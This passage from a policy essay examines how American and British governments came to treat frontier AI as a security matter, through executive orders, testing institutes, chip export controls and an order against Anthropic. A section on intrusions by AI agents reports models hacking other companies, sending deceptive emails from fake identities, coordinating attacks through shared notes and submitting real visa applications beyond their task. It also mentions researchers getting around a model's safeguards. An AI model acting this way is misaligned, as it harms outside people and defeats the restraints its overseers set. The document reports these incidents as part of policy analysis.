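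### Capabilities and rivals

Defenders of the prediction can reply that officials had real developments to respond to, as well as lobbying. China issued a plan for AI in 2017, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* recounts that Xi Jinping told officials in October 2018 to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies. American companies released GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022, and DeepSeek showed with R1 that a Chinese developer could get close to the frontier.

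But they may have exaggerated one part of it, China's pursuit of superintelligence. Transformer points out that China's main programme for spreading AI through its economy does not mention AGI, and that Beijing has not gathered the country's computing power into one project. China competes hard in AI but apparently is not racing to build a superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and warn the United States against provoking such a race.

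A rival's behaviour can be a response to the predictions. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned on a supposed "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. American intelligence found the next year that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and by the end of the decade the Soviet Union had built up a comparable force. The Soviets had other reasons to build missiles, including their retreat over Cuba in 1962. But by 1970 an American who had believed in the gap could have cited the large Soviet arsenal as confirmation.

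American chip controls may be having a similar effect. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how Chinese developers adapted to the controls by building models that need less computing power and by using weaker chips that Nvidia could still sell them. If Beijing now puts more money into domestic chips and models because of the controls, that spending is poor evidence that the fears behind the controls were correct.

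A government that distrusts the forecasters and intervenes anyway could help separate the two explanations. The second Trump administration comes close. It repealed Biden's order and opposed new regulation, and its adviser Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction, but it still forced Anthropic's models off the market. That favours the explanation based on capabilities, although officials had already quarrelled with Anthropic over military use and may have been readier to act against it than against another company.

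*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) finds that the United States, the European Union and China describe the dangers of AI in similar ways but adopt different policies because their institutions work differently. How governments describe the dangers therefore cannot by itself explain what they do. A stronger test would compare countries with similar AI industries and similar rivals but very different levels of lobbying by companies.

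Officials' experience with AI models offers another test of the argument. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) predicts that officials can more easily turn AI into a security issue when the danger is abstract and people have no direct experience to compare it with. If so, restrictions should loosen as officials use the models and find them ordinary. If capabilities matter more, restrictions should tighten after government testers see what the models can do, even when the companies object.

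The best evidence would be the papers officials read before making each decision, but governments usually keep these secret for decades. A memo that repeated a company's claims would support the argument, while one that relied on the government's own tests or intelligence would count against it. Axios reported in January 2025 that Biden's senior officials had privately talked about beating China more than anything else, so they probably believed what they said in public, but this doesn't show who or what had convinced them.

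## Whether governments came to treat advanced AI as a security matter

Officials' orders, budgets and appointments on AI are public, though their private reasons are mostly still secret. Between October 2023 and December 2026, two American presidents issued orders about frontier models, Britain and the United States each set up an institute to test such models, and President Trump put his director of national intelligence in charge of an AI task force. These acts are a harder test of the claim that governments would see advanced AI as a security matter than the export controls on chips that began in 2022, because a government that issues an order about models is treating a successful American product as a possible danger, while a chip ban mainly hurts a rival country.

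### Biden's order and memorandum

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, after officials had seen from ChatGPT and GPT-4 how fast general-purpose models were improving. Its main binding requirement (Federal Register, 2023) applied to companies that were training the most powerful models or planned to. They had to tell the Commerce Department what they were training, how they kept intruders out, who held the model weights, and how they guarded those weights. They also had to report the results of *red-team tests*, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful behaviour out of a model. Until official testing guidance appeared, those reports had to cover any tests on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software flaws, and on whether a model could copy itself.

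The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication). For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup>. Owners of data centres that could in theory perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second for AI training had to report those too. At full capacity, such a data centre would reach the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in about twelve days. Outside researchers estimated that training GPT-4 had taken about a fifth of that threshold, so Biden's officials were asking mainly about models that did not exist yet.

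Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, and Commerce had to consult the secretaries of state, defence and energy and the director of national intelligence about which models and data centres to cover. This is fairly strong recognition of AI as a security matter, although a civilian department ran the scheme and much of the rest of the order dealt with discrimination, consumers and jobs. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The duty had lasted less than fifteen months.

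The order also called for a national security memorandum on AI, which Biden signed on 24 October 2024. It gave instructions to government agencies but required nothing of companies. Biden told the intelligence agencies to prioritize identifying foreign spying on American AI developers. He told the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, to develop classified tests of what models could do in cyberattacks, and the Energy Department to develop similar tests for nuclear dangers. Within six months, the Commerce Department was to test at least two frontier models before their release, if developers agreed.

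The memorandum comes closer than the order to what forecasters described in the 2010s. In it, Biden ordered intelligence agencies to protect private AI laboratories and the NSA to test the laboratories' products. Ten years earlier, Bostrom had doubted that intelligence agencies were looking hard for dangerous AI projects. Trump revoked the order but not the memorandum, though he told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memorandums.

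### The British and American institutes

Neither the British nor the American government could judge a frontier model without people who knew how to test one. Britain moved first, setting up a task force in 2023 with £100 million to spend. Its chair was Ian Hogarth, an investor who had predicted in *AI Nationalism* that governments would have to act and was now helping to fulfil that prediction. That November, at a summit at Bletchley Park, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak turned the task force into the AI Safety Institute. The same week, the Biden administration announced an American institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Commerce Department.

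Neither institute has had the legal power to demand a model or delay a release, so both depend on agreements with developers. In August 2024 the American institute signed the first such agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, covering research, testing and evaluation, as Wccftech reported in *Sovereign AI Plays Officially Arrive*. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the companies released them. A former federal official told CyberScoop, in *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, that early government testing had involved "a lot of hand holding" from developers, who explained what they expected a model to do.

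Both governments changed their institute's name in 2025 and dropped the word "safety".

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| Legal power over developers | None | None |
| Access to models before release | By agreement | By agreement |
| Yearly budget in 2026 | About eight times the American figure | $10 million |
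| Staff | More than 100 technical staff by 2025 | Far fewer, with departures in 2026 |
| New name in 2025 | AI Security Institute (February) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (June) |
| Main subjects after the change | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, crime | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, foreign models |
| Publishing in the summer of 2026 | Published findings about named models | Stopped publishing its test reports |

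British ministers described their change as a turn towards security, and said the institute would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. The American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said his change was a move away from regulation, and complained that others had used national security as a cover for censorship and rules. Yet he gave the renamed centre much the same list of dangers as the British institute. That September the centre published an assessment that judged the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models less capable and less secure than American ones, a conclusion that served both national security and American sales.

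The American centre then declined. Its new director lost the job within days of starting in April 2026, and his replacement resigned after a few months, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). By August members of Congress were asking why the centre no longer published its findings. In the autumn it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump ordered the government to call AI "super intelligence". Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared this would let politicians soften its findings to please the industry, while others hoped it would bring the centre more influence and money.

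Spending on AI institutes is a misleading measure of how seriously Britain and the United States take the danger. Britain's institute spends far more than its American counterpart, even though most of the models are built in the United States. But the American government also has the NSA and the Energy Department's weapons laboratories, whose budgets are far larger than the British institute's. Those agencies work in secret, so the public and Congress learn much less from their tests.

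### Repeal and the AI Action Plan

Trump replaced Biden's order on 23 January 2025 with a short one about removing barriers to American leadership in AI. The following month Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that too much restriction would paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. The administration also cut about a third of the staff of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps hospitals, utilities and civilian departments defend their computers. *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) puts the loss at around 1,000 people. CISA would matter a great deal once AI models could break into computer systems, so the cut is some evidence that the new administration did not yet take that danger seriously.

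In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which Trump's January order had called for. The plan recommended faster construction of data centres, fewer regulations and more exports of American AI. It also proposed that the renamed centre test frontier models for national security risks and that agencies prepare for AI incidents. None of these proposals placed any duty on developers. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 CNAS report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, called the plan an ambitious foundation but "a high-level blueprint" that left open who would have the authority to carry it out.

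Egan and her colleagues expected voluntary information-sharing to fail as developers came to have more to lose from openness. They wanted officials to draft a plan for mandatory testing and reporting in case it was needed. They also worried that governments would act too late if they waited for proof, because defences take time to build. A model tested that concern about five months later.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the order of June 2026

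In the spring of 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could exploit software flaws at an unprecedented pace. The company withheld the model from the public but let a group of companies use it, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems before anyone else had similar tools. *White House postpones executive order on AI* (Gold and Holmes, 2026) says the Trump administration had been fairly hands-off about AI regulation until then.

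Mythos gave urgency to an old warning that an attacker with such a model might find weaknesses in the software of a bank or a power company faster than the owner could fix them. Most owners had no access to the model. Binkley (2026) reported in *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* that banks were among the institutions that raised the alarm. This may be why the Treasury took a leading part in the response. In early May, NIST announced that large technology companies would share unreleased models with the government for security testing, but by 21 May the announcement had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website.

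The White House was meanwhile drafting an executive order under which developers would voluntarily give the government a new model up to 90 days before release. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026) noted that this closely resembled a central part of the Biden order Trump had repealed. Trump invited technology executives to a signing ceremony on 21 May but called it off a few hours beforehand. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and everyone else, and he did not want to get in the way of that lead.

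According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026), which relays reporting by Semafor, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had each telephoned the president in the preceding hours to object. They argued that even a voluntary review would slow American companies in competition with Chinese ones. They also had money at stake. Musk's SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, had published the prospectus for its share sale on 20 May. The industry was divided, with OpenAI supporting the original draft and other companies wanting a limit of about two weeks.

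On 2 June, Trump signed a revised version as Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave officials 60 days to create a classified way of measuring how good a model is at cyberattacks. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order also set up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, where AI companies and infrastructure operators coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes.

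The lobbying firm BGR, in its *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), found two notable differences between the May draft and the signed text. The signed text cut the period from 90 days to 30 and added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the scheme's drafters had to consult. It kept the NSA's role and the classified tests. The objections had weakened the order's demands on companies but had not changed its assessment of the danger.

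Compared with Biden's order, Trump's gives security officials more authority and developers fewer duties. Biden's order required developers to report to a civilian department on any model above a fixed amount of computing power. Under Trump's, an intelligence chief decides which models are dangerous by testing what they can do. This is a better measure than computing power, because a small model can be better at hacking than a large one. But developers can decline to take part, and the order bars officials from using the scheme to create compulsory licences. Officials can still use other laws, and they forced two Anthropic models off the market the same month.

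Officials finished the details of the scheme in time for a White House meeting with developers on 4 August, but declined to publish them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, pieced together the main points from reports and a source familiar with the briefing. The scheme covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that present a "national security risk", although officials had not clearly defined either term. The government keeps the model in a secure environment during the review and logs all access to it, and the developer's own employees may have to limit their use of it. If companies follow that last provision, the government will have some influence over how developers use their own models internally.

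People with opposing views on AI regulation complained about the secrecy. Adam Thierer, the R Street Institute scholar who opposes government control of AI, called the scheme a "de facto licensing regime". Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who had proposed a civilian regulator, said officials were burying AI policy "inside the national security apparatus". Both were objecting to something close to securitisation.

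### The intrusions by AI agents

The June order mainly addressed people who might misuse AI, such as criminals and foreign adversaries. It included instructions for prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers and for protecting American developers from theft, but nothing about a model that breaks into a system without being told to. Biden's order had at least called for test results on self-replication.

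That summer, several developers disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI researchers explained at a security conference that the agents had been leaving notes for one another since May and went on to share partial attacks on an improvised message board. Anthropic and Meta then reported that their models had entered other companies' systems after someone misconfigured a test and left it connected to the internet.

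Britain's AI Security Institute reported that two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests in July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails to people who maintained software there. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. Nolan notes that researchers still did not fully understand why the models had turned from the test environment to real targets.

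These incidents explain less about the August scheme than their timing suggests. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) described the White House meeting as following a series of incidents in which models seemed to go rogue. But Trump's 60-day deadline, set in June, ran out on 1 August, three days before the meeting, so officials would have had to finish the scheme by about then even if nothing had gone wrong in July. The incidents may have affected details such as the secure environment.

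Their influence is much clearer in the autumn. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department between May and August. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when the form failed to load, the model found the real one online and submitted that instead. The department processed none of the applications and said its systems had not been compromised. Within days the White House demanded that developers disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm.

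On 16 October NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. The agencies recommend assuming that agents will often find and exploit gaps in their restraints, and preparing ways to stop them quickly. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains the agencies' new term "control incident", which means an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's restrictions. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which the computer system is the victim, a control incident is caused by the AI system itself. The agencies exclude cases in which an attacker tricks an agent with hidden instructions, because someone did instruct the agent.

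In most of the political forecasts of the 2010s, governments would see AI as a weapon or a prize in a contest between states. By October 2026 the NSA was also treating a company's loss of control over its own software as a security problem. Bostrom had written at length about that danger, but the security writers, who mostly discussed narrow systems, had said much less about it.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

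On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, each company promised four layers of checks. The first is a set of internal controls that watch for dangerous abilities and stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. A separate internal team checks that those controls work, an outside auditor checks them again, and an independent committee of the company's board oversees the process.

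The promises are voluntary, though Trump called them "morally binding", and the signatories said it might eventually make sense to turn them into law. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, noted that companies were already taking some of these steps or had already promised to, so the accord restricted developers very little when they signed it. But it showed that Trump, who had repealed Biden's safety rules, now wanted to be seen supervising something similar.

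Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of it. Despite his intelligence post, Clayton made his career in finance and once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members, and the Hindustan Times lists Sacks as an outside participant. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) quotes Trump as saying the force was first of all meant to ensure that America "continues to lead the World".

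The Force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting, on 15 October. That gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to make its recommendations. Its report to Trump must cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. Under the charter, the Force will reportedly also consider whether the law should require developers to tell the government about breaches, hacks and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Michael is to design the reporting system, and the president's science advisers are to write a separate report on the risks. Members discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

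Trump created the Force without an act of Congress, and a future president could abolish it just as easily. Congress has given it no powers, so it cannot fine a developer, inspect a data centre or order a model's withdrawal. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports of incidents, but the Force had no penalty of its own to impose. Its warnings are still more than advice, because some members control agencies with legal powers, most obviously Ferguson, whose commission was already investigating the leading developers.

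Clayton wanted to sound tougher than the accord. In a television interview reported by MeriTalk (2026), he said that Americans wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat" and that a company whose product hacks a website is responsible for what the product does. He cited the visa applications as a reason to consider mandatory reporting. But he also wanted to avoid holding developers back and expected the rules to come out of discussions with them.

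On 3 December officials met the six companies to agree on dates. CNA (2026), citing a White House statement, reported that by 31 December each company would form its internal team, hire its outside auditor and announce how it planned to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 minimum standards for internal controls would be in place, and the companies would "aim" to have their board committees meet. The dates make the accord easier to check, since anyone can see whether a company has made its announcement on time. The White House did not mention any consequence for a company that misses a deadline.

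In the same statement, officials repeated the government's view that recent discoveries by AI companies relating to cryptography, the mathematics behind secure communication, posed no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA has cared about cryptographic research for decades, and AI companies had now become a source of it.

Congress could give the Force's demands legal weight. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin, a podcast host who favours strong rules, reports that the Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the November elections, and that several Republican senators also want action on AI. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a Trump veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even a united Democratic party would need 40 more in the House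 and 11 more in the Senate. Wiblin thinks an override would be difficult for a broad bill but possible for narrower measures, such as compulsory incident reports.

### Security aims and commercial aims

In its fact sheet on the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House promises stronger cybersecurity and protection for critical infrastructure, as well as continued American leadership in AI.

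Security aims explain why the administration acted, which dangers it chose to address and which officials it put in charge. If it had cared only about the industry, it would have had no reason to classify its tests or let the head of the NSA decide which models were dangerous. Commercial aims better explain why it asked so little of the companies. If security had been its only concern, it would probably have kept the 90-day review, which Tech Times reports that its own national security officials had wanted. It would also have hesitated to leave out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Nolan observes that these include the Chinese models that worry Washington most. And it could have used the Defense Production Act, as Frazier and Rozenshtein proposed in May, to question developers every quarter about their most capable systems, including unreleased ones.

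Trump might reject this distinction. If the main danger is that China will overtake the United States, anything that slows American companies is also a security risk, and cancelling the May ceremony was a security decision. He may well believe this, but the argument also suits the companies very well and could justify refusing almost any restriction. It fits the evidence less well after the summer, when officials were responding to a danger from American models that had nothing to do with China.

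Public opinion also mattered. The September meeting took place five weeks before the elections, and the Associated Press described it as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI. In Dafoe's Sputnik example, voters were frightened while experts stayed calm. In 2026 many experts were worried too, so it is hard to tell how much voters' fears contributed.

The reversals of 2025 changed what companies had to do more than which dangers governments worried about. Trump ended compulsory reporting, and the United States and Britain both dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes, but cyberattacks and biological weapons remained on the agenda. The reporting requirement had been the strongest federal rule on frontier models, but it rested on an executive order, so Trump could revoke it on his own. Sixteen months later he signed an order that brought back voluntary government testing,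 after a model had shown that it could threaten computer security. This supports the forecasters' view that capable systems would force governments to pay attention, but gives less support to the idea that governments would then impose compulsory rules. By early December 2026 Trump had not restored Biden's requirement that developers report what they were training.

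## Whether governments restrict access to chips and models

The US government relied mostly on voluntary arrangements with American developers but was much firmer with foreign buyers. Since October 2022 it has used binding export controls to keep the chips that train frontier models out of China, and in June 2026 it used the same body of law against two American models. These controls are the best test of the intervention claim, the prediction that governments would use state power to restrict advanced AI. Breaking them can be a crime, and two presidents with very different views on regulation have used them.

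### The chip rules of 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. Companies needed a licence, which BIS would normally refuse, to send China any chip that reached two limits at once. The first limit was a score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. The second was a rate of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. Developers train frontier models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so chips with slow connections are less useful for training. Nvidia's A100, then a standard training chip, reached both limits, with a score of 4,992 and a data rate of exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

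The rule also covered the machines that make advanced chips, and it applied to chips made outside the United States. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, but it uses American tools and software, and the United States claims authority under its export law over products made with them.

The restrictions covered only chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia could avoid them by slowing down one feature. It began selling China the A800, an A100 with its connections cut to 400 gigabytes a second, and later the H800, a similar version of its newer H100. Both did arithmetic as fast as the originals.

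BIS closed this gap in October 2023. The new rule dropped the connection limit and required a licence for any data-centre chip with an arithmetic score, now called *total processing performance* (TPP), of 4,800 or more. To stop companies from wiring together many small chips instead, BIS added a measure of *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. Exporters also had to notify BIS before selling China certain weaker chips, including many with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800.

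Nvidia then designed the H20, which performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Its TPP is 296 times 8, or 2,368, just under 2,400.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Connections (gigabytes a second) | Sale to China under the 2022 rule | Sale to China under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No licence | Licence |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Licence | Licence |
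| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not yet on sale | No licence until April 2025 |

The H20 was slow at the arithmetic that training requires, but it read its memory faster than the H100, and memory speed matters more for running a finished model. BIS had set its limits with training in mind. By 2025 developers were using far more computing power to run models, so the H20 was more useful to them than its TPP suggests.

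The 2022 rule applied to China, and BIS soon added Macau. The 2023 rule extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. Hogan Lovells' *US intensifies export control restrictions on semiconductor and supercomputing activities* (2023) explains that BIS chose countries it thought posed security risks or might pass chips on. BIS would normally approve sales to most of them and refuse sales to China. The 2023 rule also covered companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo, wherever their data centres were.

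When the US Commerce Department restricted SenseTime and other Chinese AI companies in 2019, it cited repression in Xinjiang. Its Bureau of Industry and Security said the later rules were meant to limit China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage", a reason close to what the forecasters had described.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have covered most of the world. Under the rule, 18 close allies could buy chips freely, and countries under an arms embargo could buy almost none. Most other countries would each get a default allowance equal to about 50,000 H100s through 2027. Data-centre companies that met American security standards could get permission to exceed that allowance.

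The rule also created the first American export control on model weights. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, it applied to the most advanced closed models, starting with those trained using 10<sup>26</sup> operations or more, the same threshold as Biden's reporting requirement. A developer would have needed a licence to send the weights of such a model to a data centre in many countries. The control did not cover published weights. It restricted only the transfer of weights, so a customer in Brazil could still have used a model running in Virginia.

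The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before most of the AI Diffusion Rule's requirements were due to begin, that it would not enforce them. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled American innovation. The administration did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026, so its control on model weights remained formally in place for eighteen months after the announcement.

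Officials also created a loophole when they dropped the rule, because it had rewritten parts of the 2023 controls. Exporters were no longer sure whether they needed a licence to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary in a country such as Malaysia. BIS did not clarify this until 31 May 2026, when it issued guidance confirming that the 2023 requirement still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that it was unclear how many chips had been exported through the loophole by then. The guidance let data centres keep using the chips they already had.

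### Selling chips to China for a share of the money

In April 2025, the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip in China, and Nvidia had to write off billions of dollars of inventory. In July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met the president, officials said they would grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the decision was part of a trade deal under which China would supply rare-earth magnets. In August, Trump announced that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from sales of such chips to China.

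Nvidia did not immediately receive licences to export its H20 chips after the US government permitted the sales. Tom's Hardware (2025) reported that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issues the licences, had lost experienced staff and left important posts empty. In 2023, BIS had reportedly answered applications in 38 days. The shortage of officials restricted chip exports for a while in 2025.

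The 15% payment was legally doubtful because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control law of 2018 forbids the government from charging for licence applications. On 8 December 2025, Trump decided to let China buy the H200, which has almost seven times the TPP of the H20, in return for a 25% share. A rule in January 2026 required an independent laboratory in the United States to test each type of chip before export, so the chips passed through the country on their way to China. At the same time, Trump imposed a 25% tariff on imports of such chips, which let the government collect its share when the chips arrived from Taiwan instead of when they left for China.

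Under the January rule, BIS would decide licence applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case, rather than presume that it would refuse them. Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers, and a chip's shipments to China could not exceed half of its sales in the United States. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) points out that BIS would still normally refuse to let a Chinese company's data centre outside China have the same chips. This is odd, because American inspectors could probably visit a building in Malaysia more easily than one in Shanghai.

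In November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the licence records, which are usually secret. Between December 2025 and May 2026 companies asked to send China 3.4 million chips, and Commerce approved about 879,000, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Almost a third were for four companies that the Pentagon lists as having military backing: Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD. The Diffusion Rule's default allowance would have given a country such as India or Brazil fewer chips over three years than Commerce approved for China every two weeks on average.

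Far fewer chips reached China than the United States had approved. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that none had arrived by May, and that in July a Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that deliveries had begun but were very few. Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, found large approved orders still marked "not shipped". Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China. The low deliveries are poor evidence of American strictness, because Commerce had approved many more chips and Beijing was discouraging its companies from buying American ones.

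The administration did have a security argument for selling. Kessler, announcing the January rule for the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), said that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". The idea is that Chinese developers who build on Nvidia's chips will put less effort into replacing them. Ding and Dafoe's dependency logic gives this some support, because Washington can later cut off a rival that relies on American chips. But this is no reason to take 25% of the price, since the payment does not make a chip any less useful to the Chinese army. There is also little reason to require a licence for a chip that would not help the army.

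The H20 and H200 sales count against the strongest version of the prediction, in which officials who see AI as decisive for national power stop treating it as ordinary commerce. Lutnick traded access to a controlled chip for magnets, and Trump traded access for money. But Trump kept Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell chips out of the H200 deal, and no administration since 2022 has let Nvidia freely sell China its best current chip.

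### The November 2026 rule on renting chips

Chinese developers could also rent chips in other countries, which the earlier rules did little to prevent. On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule to stop this. A company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will give a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch estimate that this is the computing power of about 750 H100s or H200s.

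Earlier chip controls mainly covered where a chip went and who received it, but the November rule also covers how the chip is used afterwards. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre operator abroad that later starts renting its American chips to a Chinese company, above the limit, must get permission from BIS. Operators already doing so must get a licence within 90 days. Exporters must check who owns the data centre's customers, and should treat an operator's refusal to answer as a warning sign. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as product suggestions in an online shop.

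BIS also began requiring licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it thought chips sent there were especially likely to end up in other countries. Companies headquartered in the United States can avoid this requirement by filing monthly reports. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* relays reports that Samsung and TSMC halted some shipments to Chinese customers and that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million lease of Nvidia chips in Indonesia. These effects appeared within days, which suggests the rental gap had mattered.

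The timing suggests that the government had reasons beyond a new security assessment. Huang had resigned from Nvidia days earlier, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who had run Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Justice Department has not publicly alleged wrongdoing by Nvidia. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) says Commerce was trying to look tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling. BIS published the rule just as Trump was leaving to meet Xi Jinping, and Trump had often threatened China with technology restrictions before such meetings.

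A year earlier Trump had opened sales of the H200. Commerce then approved 75,000 of them for Alibaba, a hundred times as many as Alibaba may now rent abroad without a licence. The two policies are legally compatible, since both leave the decision to officials, but a company planning a data centre would have found it hard to predict the rental rule from the sales policy. On 20 November Trump told reporters that the United States was not allowing any data centres to go to other countries, and said he had not yet briefed his officials, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

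### The order to Anthropic in June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards that blocked help with hacking and some other subjects. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a limited group of approved users. American and British officials had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the preceding weeks. The administration still asked Anthropic to hold back the models but failed to persuade it, an official told Axios, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

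Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Lutnick. From then on it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, whether in the United States or abroad. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Within hours the company had switched off both models for everyone.

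The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but it took effect at once, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. People who sign up with an email address and a credit card do not usually provide proof of nationality. Other companies had also built the models into their own software, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that a foreign employee of such a company might use a model without logging in to it. To obey the order while still serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to know the nationality of its customers' staff as well as its own users.

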